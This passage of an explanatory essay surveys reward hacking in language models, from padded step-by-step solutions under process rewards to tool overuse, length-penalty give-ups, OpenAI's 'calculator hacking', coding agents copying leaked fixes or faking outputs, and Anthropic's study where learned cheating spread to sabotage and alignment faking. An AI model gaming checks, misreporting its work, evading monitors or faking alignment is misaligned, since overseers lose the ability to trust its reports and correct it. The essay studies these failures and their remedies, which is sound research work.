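Instructions had a more consistent effect in the games. Roth and colleagues told the models simply to win, to win and follow the rules, or to win without hacks and unintended behaviour. Every model used fewer exploits as the wording became stricter, though the rate did not reach zero. Some prompts threatened to replace the player with another model if it lost. These threats had surprisingly little effect, and Claude and Gemini used exploits less often when they received them.

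In these exploits, the agent takes a shortcut to a single success and doesn't prolong the episode or collect the same reward twice. The results suggest that a written instruction is a weak defence against an exploit that raises the score, but none of the experiments included a warning against farming.

### Exploiting a second time

One experiment by Roth and colleagues more closely resembles farming by repetition. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and access to a file containing the answer each time. Models often played several games before first using the file, but after that they almost always used it again, which the researchers call "addictive" behaviour.

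The evidence doesn't fully support the word. A model that has read the file once remembers that it exists and how to reach it, so reading it again takes much less effort. Comparing the rate after a first exploit with the overall rate also mixes different kinds of run. Suppose a model finds the file in the first game in half of its runs and uses it from then on, but never looks for it in the other half. Its overall rate is 50 per cent and its rate after a first exploit is 100 per cent, even if using the file has no effect on its willingness to use it again.

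The behaviour of Qwen and Kimi supports this more mundane explanation. They never used the file over ten games in this experiment, but they read it every time the instructions gave its location, even though they had no earlier exploit to repeat. Researchers could separate habit from knowledge by comparing a model that has used the file with one that has only been told where it is.

The experiment had 20 runs for each of the three models and covered one game and one exploit. Each use of the exploit ends a game instead of prolonging it, so this isn't quite farming. But a sequence of games resembles a long episode with a reward that renews, and a model that has found an easy way to collect that reward keeps using it. If an agent with lasting memory works on many similar tasks, one discovery could affect every later task.

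### Penalties during training

A penalty during training changes the policy itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model on tasks with known loopholes, using a second program as a monitor that lowered the reward when it detected reward hacking. Simple monitors did little to prevent reward hacking, and the model learned to evade them. Better-designed monitors reduced it, in some cases to its level before training. Including easier problems in a coding task also made reward hacking rarer and delayed its onset, with or without a monitor. This is consistent with what Roth and colleagues found when they made games harder.

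All the runs used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance. An unknown exploit would be harder for a monitor to detect, and a larger model might evade the monitor in other ways.

In one of the tasks, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, their accuracy and the overall quality. It learned to add many facts, true or not, because the reward gained from extra detail outweighed the reward lost from inaccuracy. This resembles farming a respawning enemy in a platform game, since each invented fact adds a little more reward within the same answer. The best text-based monitor stopped this behavior almost completely, while one based on the model's internal activity barely reduced it.

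## Language models trained on step-by-step rewards

The model that padded its biographies earned more reward for each fact it added. A model can similarly earn more on reasoning tasks by adding steps when the designers reward every step as well as the final answer.

### How a score for each step becomes a loop

The simplest reward for a maths problem is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward gives the training algorithm no information about which steps helped. As with a distant goal in a game, a weak model may also receive it too rarely to learn from it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model ended up solving the problem in about 10 per cent of attempts when rewarded only for the final answer, and in 92 per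 cent when given partial credit for five intermediate results.

A process reward model gives such credit without a hand-made list for each problem. It is often a second language model that outputs a number, instead of text, for each step. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that the number can represent either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it is expected to contribute to a correct final answer. Neither directly measures whether the step was needed. If a solution states the same true equation ten times, every copy is correct and the solution can still reach the right answer.

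The language model also controls how many steps there are. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, it ends its own episode by producing a marker that closes the response. Suppose the return is the sum of the step scores,

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

and each score lies between 0 and 1. Every extra step then raises the return, even one that the process reward model rates as probably wrong. A six-step solution with a score of 0.9 per step returns 5.4, and twenty needless steps at the same score bring it to 23.4. The scores work like a survival bonus, and only the maximum length of a response limits the total.

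### Correct steps that add nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, reported early evidence that models exploit this. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. To label steps for the process reward model, they had another language model write eight continuations from each step, and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A needless step passes this test easily because the language model can ignore it when writing the continuation.

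Before training, the model solved 24.9 per cent of the test problems. Training on the final answer alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When the researchers added the process scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after the first pass through the data and fell further in later passes. Meanwhile, the responses grew longer and contained many more steps.

When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the model began one response with the heading "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. It continued with similar headings down to "Solve", which scored 0.93, but didn't do any of the things the headings named. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, which required more than 140 steps. In the settings Gao and colleagues give for their experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points and a step up to 1, so six headings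 at 0.93 would earn more than a correct answer.

This is clearer evidence of farming than most of the game reports, because the researchers measured accuracy as well as reward and included a comparison run without the process scores. They also padded a correct solution by hand, adding nonsense steps in one version and repeating a middle step in another. The process reward model gave both versions a much higher return than the original.

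### Clip and Delta on five steps

Gao and colleagues tested two ways to remove the profit from extra steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

clipped reward = min(score − η, 0).

The second, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, because the reward for the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. The table applies each rule separately to an invented five-step solution, with η = 0.8.

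| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

If the model repeats step 3 three more times, at a score of 0.9 each, the plain sum rises from 4.2 to 6.9. Under Clip the total stays at −0.1, because each repeat adds zero. A filler step that scored only 0.2 would lower the Clip total by 0.6.

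Delta leaves the total at 0.9. The added copies contribute 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 each, and the sum telescopes, as it does in potential-based shaping:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ = r₁.

Only the score of the first step remains. The model can still gain by writing a first step that scores well, but it gains at most one point, however long the response is.

Two familiar remedies are less reliable. With a penalty for each step, repeating a step still raises the total as long as the penalty is smaller than the step's score. Dividing the total by the number of steps lets a model raise its average by repeating its best step. In the example, the three copies raise the average from 0.84 to 0.86. In another of Gao and colleagues' padding tests, which repeated the last sentence of a correct solution, the padded version eventually earned a higher return than the original under both remedies.

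With Clip and Delta together, accuracy on MATH reached 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent when only the final answer was rewarded. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, adding the repaired process scores changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose its most probable next word. The gains were larger, up to 1.8 points, when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. The repairs stopped the damage, but the process scores then added little to the accuracy achieved by rewarding the final answer alone.

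Clip never gives a step a reward above zero, so it can encourage the model to stop early, as other negative step rewards do. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh this incentive.

### Crediting only the worst step

When people use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions, they commonly judge each one by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can spoil a proof. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule during training instead of summing the step rewards. The worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score as credit, since the earlier steps led up to it. Steps after the worst one receive zero.

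They illustrate the difference with a response from a real training run, where the task was to rotate one complex number around another. The response has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Subtracting each of their summed returns from the one before it gives the step scores below, and the last column applies the strict minimum rule.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
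|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps get positive credit even though the answer is wrong, so training makes them more likely. Every calculating step gets negative credit, including step 4, which scored 0.90. The model therefore learns to plan without calculating. Under the minimum, no step of this failed solution gets positive credit.

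In practice the researchers used a smoothed version, which multiplies each score r by a weight

exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then sums as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value they trained with, the first five steps in the example get −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two about −0.01. The rest of the training code stays the same.

Using the minimum also removes the gain from padding, because an extra step can lower the lowest score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. However, it creates a weaker incentive to stop early, and by itself gives the model no reason to finish the problem. If the model in the example had stopped after the three planning steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75. A complete and correct solution that began with the same three steps could score no higher than 0.75, and a wrong one would score lower.

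### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty. Their process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect. They compared training on process scores alone, on checked final answers alone, and on a mixture of the two, with process scores for every problem and checked answers for a randomly chosen tenth.

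With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, where a step is one update of the model. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 for the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any training. The mixture collapsed at the same point, so checked answers for a tenth of the problems were not enough to rescue the sum. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. These are the average benchmark scores:

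| Base model | Before training | Checked answers only | Process scores, minimum credit | Minimum credit plus a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 average is less impressive than it looks, because most of the gain from adding the checked answers came from one of the five benchmarks. AMC23 rose from 60.0 to 82.5, while the average of the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. The researchers also report the best saved version of each model, so their results don't show what happened later in a run. The gap between summed and minimum credit is far too large for either point to explain.

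The two experiments with summed scores went wrong in different ways, perhaps because the scores had different ranges. Gao and colleagues' process reward model never gave a negative score, so extra steps raised the total and the responses filled up with them. Cheng and colleagues' reward model gave wrong steps negative scores. Calculating therefore risked a penalty that planning did not, and the language model learned to avoid calculating.

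### Planning without solving, one step, and no steps

Cheng and colleagues sorted the reward hacking in their runs into three types. The first, thinking without solving, is the one in the example. In another case of this type, the problem was to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model described seven steps, such as rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities and combining the constants, but never put in a number. They add that copying the style of high-scoring steps isn't always bad, since habits such as checking one's work improve reasoning.

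In the second type, the model wrote its whole solution as one step. The cause was a baseline, an average that training algorithms subtract from the reward so that each response is judged relative to others. One version subtracted an average step reward at every step. If that average is 0.1, a two-step response loses 0.2 and a ten-step response loses 1.0, even if both earned the same total. The software recognised a new step by a blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In the published example, the model calculates the median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32, and gets √545 (about 23.3) instead of 30. A process reward model can't show where a single-step solution went wrong. The researchers removed this incentive by spreading the baseline over the maximum length of a response instead of over its steps.

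The third type was the most common when process scores were the only reward. The model gave empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, and it gave these replies high scores even though nothing followed them.

This resembles early ending, but the incentive is different. The model ends its episode almost at once, and under the minimum rule any further step could only lower its score. However, its reward comes from the reply itself, which the scorer overvalues. The agent in the pursuit game gained nothing from the crash itself and crashed to escape penalties that its designers had intended. Giving "Thank you." a low score would remove the model's incentive, whereas measuring the pursuit agent's reward more accurately would have changed nothing.

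Minimum credit delayed this failure but didn't prevent it. With process scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached its average of 49.3, and then, around step 270, the process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The researchers saw the same failure in every run that used only process scores, and consider it inevitable with this kind of scorer. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it, since an empty reply can't contain the right answer. They also suggest using a process reward model that writes out an assessment before scoring, but left that for later work.

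In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. Long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers first appeared five updates before training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker gave them full marks, which reinforced the repetition. When the researchers gave such responses no reward, the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition measure couldn't detect. The rewards fell along with the accuracy, so the model wasn't gaining from the repetition by the time training collapsed, although the behavior resembles farming.

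### Repeated critiques and repeated milestones

Reports from 2026 describe similar repetition outside ordinary maths solutions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques of two replies and choose the better one. Because the better reply is easy to guess, they also rewarded critiques that matched those written by people.

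They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Extra critiques can never lower recall, so the model learned to produce a great many of them. Its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

The researchers then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own critiques that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

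Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, although F1 should discourage irrelevant critiques because they lower precision. Responses became extremely long, and the model chose the better reply less often even as the reward for matching rose.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score, but it may have done so by raising precision. Suppose a person made four points and the model wrote five critiques, two of which match two of those points. Recall is 0.5, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. If the model repeats one matching critique five more times and the scorer counts every copy, seven of its ten critiques match, so precision rises to 0.7 and F1 to 0.58. Their reward function gave the bonus whenever F1 exceeded 0.5, so the repetition would earn it. The researchers responded by instructing the language model that did the scoring to check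 first for repeated arguments. They don't report how often the repetition occurred or how well the check worked.

Clay and colleagues write that models trained on partial credit frequently try to "farm" it by repeating early steps that earn reward, but they give no measurements of this behaviour. As a precaution, they subtract 0.3 from the score of a response that keeps repeating steps without reaching the answer. Their marking scheme guards against farming more directly than this penalty does, because a judge marks each of the five intermediate results only as present or absent. Repeating a result shouldn't earn more unless the judge makes a mistake.

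The researchers also worried that a model would stop halfway. If each intermediate result earned 0.15, a model could collect 0.45 from the first three and risk nothing by stopping there. They therefore set the five rewards at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so the first three total only 0.20, and gave 1.0 for the correct answer. The 92 per cent success rate suggests that partial credit can work well when it is capped and most of it comes late. But the researchers knew the solution to this one problem in detail, which is rarely possible across thousands of problems.

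### Rewards for using tools

Designers can reward more events when a language-model agent searches the web or runs programs. They may want to encourage tool use because an agent can sometimes guess the right answer without looking anything up.

*OpenReward* (2025) provides experimental evidence that rewarding tool use can make models overuse tools. It describes models that judge long answers and can search for evidence first. The designers rewarded tool use only when the final judgement was correct. The models searched too much when the designers removed this condition, and too little when they rewarded only the final judgement.

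As an invented example, suppose a correct judgement earns 1 point and each search earns 0.1. Without the condition, a model that makes twenty searches and then judges wrongly earns 2 points, while one that makes three useful searches and judges correctly earns 1.3. With the condition, the first model earns nothing. However, a model that already judges correctly would still gain from needless searches, so the rule would also need a cap on total search points. *OpenReward* doesn't claim to have eliminated the problem.

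*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a loop similar to farming a respawning enemy. Its agents earn reward for good working habits, including repeated attempts to fix a program and test it again, and a language model judges whether they showed the habit. An agent can mislead the judge by rerunning the same test command several times without changing the program. The designers added a second score for each tool use, which ordinary software calculates from fixed rules. It is −1 for behaviour such as consecutive repetition or commands that do nothing, and 0 otherwise. Since this score is never positive, an agent can't farm it. It also doesn't discourage honest work as a penalty on every step would, because a useful command scores 0. The designers write that it largely prevents the most common exploits. Fixed rules may still miss an agent that varies its command slightly each time, as Cheng and colleagues'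 model did with synonyms.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the wider problem "tool-call hacking" and describes it as subtle and prevalent among agents trained to search for information. The term covers more than farming. A search agent's choices affect which sources the designers use to calculate its reward, so it may be able to raise the reward without making unnecessary calls.

### Giving up early under a length penalty

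Designers also penalise length, because models pad their responses and long responses take time and computing power. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that without a penalty, the model's final answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. It interprets this as reward hacking by a model that had learned that longer answers score better. With the penalty, both parts grew at a reasonable pace.

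But a length penalty can make it worthwhile to stop before solving the problem. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let Acc(L) be the model's accuracy when it writes L tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce, and let the penalty be λ per token. The expected reward is

J(L) = Acc(L) − λL,

and it is highest where another token adds exactly λ to the accuracy. If accuracy levels off at some length L*, another token adds nothing there, so the best length must be shorter than L* for any penalty above zero. The model gives up some accuracy even if it optimises perfectly.

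How much it gives up depends on the problem. Suppose that accuracy on an easy problem follows

Acc(L) = 0.8 × (1 − (1 − L/4,000)²)

up to 4,000 tokens and then stays at 0.8. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best length is 3,000 tokens, and accuracy falls only to 0.75. On a hard problem, let accuracy follow the same curve but level off at 0.2. The first token now adds only 0.0001 to the accuracy, which just covers its cost, and each later token adds less. Every attempt therefore has a negative expected reward, and the best response is an empty one. The model would solve the hard problem one time in five if it tried, but it does better by giving up immediately, like the pursuit agent with little chance of a catch.

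Experiments show milder versions of this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on difficult tests such as AIME. Spreading a set total penalty evenly over the steps preserved accuracy much better, although responses were still longer than under the paper's own method. Accuracy was also strong with no penalty, but responses were 64 per cent longer than under the paper's method.

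*DLER* (2025) studied the simple rule of cutting responses off at a maximum length. The model then earned no reward in any attempt at many hard problems, so it learned mainly from easy problems that it could already solve briefly. Its responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Shorter responses earned nothing extra, so the model wasn't rationally giving up in the way the derivation describes. When the researchers balanced the training signal by resampling the problems, the model gradually learned to use the full allowance.

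Several methods weaken the length penalty early in training, while the model is still learning to solve problems. *Not All Tokens Matter* rewards length at first, which risks encouraging padding, then penalises it once accuracy stabilises. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of the Light-R1 model limited the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent an early "length collapse". Another method, DAPO, penalises only the part of a response that exceeds a set length, so a model can keep working on a hard problem or pad an easy one up to that length without penalty.

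## Observations of frontier models

The researchers who studied step scores and tool rewards chose the rewards themselves and mostly trained small models. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so most reports on these models since 2025 describe what a model did, and readers must infer why. Two cases at OpenAI look most like farming, because the models kept repeating something that didn't help the user. In most other reports, a model passes a test without doing the task.

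### A calculation presented as a search

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 releases that OpenAI studied.

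The post doesn't name the reward responsible but refers to an earlier discussion of the case. A reward for using the browser would explain the behaviour well. If every call earned a bonus, the model could farm it by calling the browser repeatedly, much as the models in *OpenReward* overused search. If the bonus came only once per answer, the model would have a reason to make one pointless call but not a second. The number of pointless calls per answer would help distinguish these cases, but the post doesn't give it.

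In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often the behaviour occurs. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Another language model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one reply in 2,800.

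This was their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. They attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service, and suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the replies. Almost the same model, given almost the same conversations, showed the habit about a twentieth as often in the simulation as it did live. An outside test may differ from the live service much more than the simulation did, so a low rate in such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the habit.

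Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. This suggests that new farming-like behaviour is uncommon in ordinary chat. But the sample excluded business customers, programmers' direct use of the models and any conversation with attached files. The checker also labelled only one reply at a time, so it could miss a loop spread over many turns.

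### The goblins

OpenAI traced another odd habit to a specific reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI noticed the words when a safety researcher asked to include them in an investigation into the chatbot's verbal tics.

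"Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that was instructed to use playful language, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers that didn't. One reward signal gave the answers with creatures higher scores than otherwise similar answers without them, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This is much better evidence of the cause than the chatbot's replies alone.

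The habit also spread beyond the personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a loop in which producing a tic makes the model more likely to produce it again. Part of the loop is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

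Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 reduced GPT-5.4's use of the creature words. But GPT-5.5, which launched without that personality, used them more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and filtered the words out of the training data. In the Codex app, it also instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

OpenAI's figures don't show whether this counts as farming. Farming in the strict sense would require two goblins in the same answer to score higher than one. Each answer is a separate episode, so if the bonus came once per answer, repeating the goblin would add nothing. The model would only have learned a habit that made every answer score slightly higher. An answer with a goblin in it can still be a good answer, so the model hadn't abandoned the task.

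The increase in GPT-5.5 also complicates the usual remedy of correcting the reward. A video game agent that continues to train under a corrected reward has no incentive to keep looping, but a language model can pick up the same habit by imitating earlier models' answers, even if training no longer rewards it.

### Why coding agents mostly cheat once

Most reports of reward hacking in large models come from coding tasks, where the usual reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Passing the same tests again adds nothing, and stopping early without passing earns 0, the same as trying and failing. This reward prevents most farming, but an agent can still gain by finding an easier way to pass. If an honest attempt passes 20 per cent of the time and copying a leaked solution passes 90 per cent of the time, training will favour copying.

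METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, described many such shortcuts in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason is that models working on RE-Bench can see the code that computes their score. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it without computing anything itself. METR's examples are mostly single shortcuts to a high score, like this one.

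Cheating can make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

Suppose, for example, that on tasks of a certain length a model succeeds honestly in 30 per cent of runs, passes by cheating in 40 per cent and fails in the other 30 per cent. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and these tasks are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and they are within it. If the cheating runs are left out, the rate is 50 per cent and the tasks are right at the edge of the horizon.

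The spread in METR's figures shows that cheating was common enough to matter. But METR observed only the finished model, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating.

### What developers found in their own training tasks

Two teams from academia and industry published reports in 2026 on training with a known reward. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. In one environment, CodeWorld, the model has to add features to existing software from a written description. It earns 1 point if all required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

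Copies of the finished code remained in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, the model used these copies in 12.33 per cent of all attempts and 42.84 per cent of rewarded attempts. These figures imply that at most 29 per cent of attempts earned any reward. Rewarding the attempts that used copies taught the model to copy. In evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a model also retrieved the official fix from the project's stored history.

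The researchers deleted the copies and the revealing histories, and protected the test files from tampering. The reward had correctly checked whether the tests passed, so it didn't need to change. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model found other shortcuts afterwards.

A second failure in the same project looks more like stalling. A language model helped to judge the results of a set of office tasks and was too lenient about faulty tool calls. One attempt earned the full reward of 1.0 even though the software had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two updates later, all 256 attempts in the training batch contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3 per cent of the model's turns. The rewards then collapsed, so by that stage the model was not gaining from the faulty calls, which the lenient judge had merely failed to discourage.

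The first repair subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error but never took the total below zero, so errors after the tenth carried no further penalty. Training went wrong again, and then a third time after the researchers cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 and halved the amount of text the model could write. They then ended each attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 updates.

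Unlike the agent in the pursuit game, a model gains nothing in these tasks by getting itself stopped, because they have no negative rewards. The researchers kept their earlier repairs in place, so the result doesn't show that the last repair would have been enough on its own.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for weak tests in 14,601 training tasks they had generated. In each task, an agent uses a computer's command line and a program checks the result. GPT-5.6 Sol classed 76.4 per cent of the tasks as having checks that a model could pass without finishing the work, and another 10.9 per cent as leaving the answer or the tests where a model could find them. It classed only 7.7 per cent as having no problem. The researchers had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest, which left 13,565.

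A model with 9 billion parameters scored 65.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of command-line tasks, after training on the repaired tasks, and 59.8 per cent after training on the originals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the scores were 29.6 and 27.3 per cent. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.0 points, so the second difference could easily be chance. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because the model relied less on shortcuts, but they don't count the shortcuts it took during training. The 76.4 per cent figure is a language model's estimate of how many tasks had checks weak enough to allow cheating, whether or not any cheating occurred.

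In a light check of the trained model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the researchers found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed fixing, then submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and typed in the results by hand. It reasoned that the test probably checked only the final state.

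Both attempts scored zero, so the scores alone would have looked like ordinary failures. However, the agent appears to have been trying to get a pass, so an observer could reasonably call this attempted reward hacking.

### When reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers began with a pretrained model, which had learned from text but not yet from rewards. They trained it on artificial documents that described ways to cheat in some of the company's coding environments. At this point, the model cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real environments from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

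In one of the cheats, the model's program exits early with a code that signals success, so the testing software records a pass even though the tests haven't run properly. The early exit earns the model the full reward for a completed task, rather than helping it avoid a loss.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it did much worse on tests of unrelated behaviour. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. In half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. The coding tasks had not rewarded either behaviour.

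When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The cheats and their rewards were the same with or without this permission, so the reward alone can't explain why misbehaviour spread beyond cheating. Anthropic suggests that a model rewarded for something it takes to be wrong learns to behave badly more generally, while a model with permission learns only to do what the prompt allows.

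These results should be generalised with caution. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats in advance and picked environments where the cheats would work, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in normal training. The cheats were also blatant, and a model that unintentionally fits its code too closely to the tests may not learn the same lesson as one that deliberately disables them. Several of the measurements also come from artificial scenarios, in which a model may behave differently than it does with real users. In the study's favour, the tasks came from a real training programme, and the model had to discover through practice that cheating earned reward.

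The result may not extend to farming, because the experiment covered shortcuts to a single reward and had no loops or stalling. An agent that circles its boat in a lagoon has no representation of the race its designers intended, so on Anthropic's explanation it has no wrongdoing to generalise from. Calculator hacking might be closer to the cheats in the experiment, because the model misdescribes what it is doing, whereas adding an unnecessary goblin does not deceive anyone. Only an experiment that rewarded such habits directly could show whether they generalise in the same way.

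### Inferring the reward from behaviour

A model can learn to search needlessly even if its developers reward only correct answers and not the searches themselves. Suppose that four in five training questions require a search and that searching carries no penalty. A model that always searches does as well as one that searches only when necessary, so it has no need to learn which questions require a search. It may then search the web for the answer to a simple sum. Imitation can also produce such habits, as it may have with GPT-5.5's references to goblins.

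The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If each search earns reward, the designers should remove or cap that reward. If searching just carries no penalty, adding a small one would be enough to teach the model when to search. The developer can find out which explanation is correct by comparing the scores of similar answers with and without the search, as OpenAI did with the creature words, or by retraining the model under a different reward. Outsiders can't do either if the model's training is secret.

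Outsiders also see less of how frontier models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence often relies on private conversations that only the developers can see. Its researchers tested a substitute by having their models write new replies in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of misbehaviour based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. OpenAI adds in a companion post that the public data are least accurate for the more technical and agentic forms of misbehaviour, which would include most of the coding shortcuts.

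Another weakness of purpose-built tests of reward hacking, including those with planted shortcuts, is that models may recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use, it labelled every record from the reward-hacking tests as a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The model also reasoned about how it might be checked or graded in 76 per cent of the reward-hacking tests, but in only 0.12 per cent of real conversations. A model that thinks about its grader that often may cheat more or less in tests than it would with users, so its test results are a poor guide to how often it cheats in normal use.

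A model's written reasoning can help when researchers have access to it. For example, it showed that the agent with the cipher knew it was cheating. But a model that writes about passing a test is describing its current goal, and it may never have been rewarded for that particular trick.
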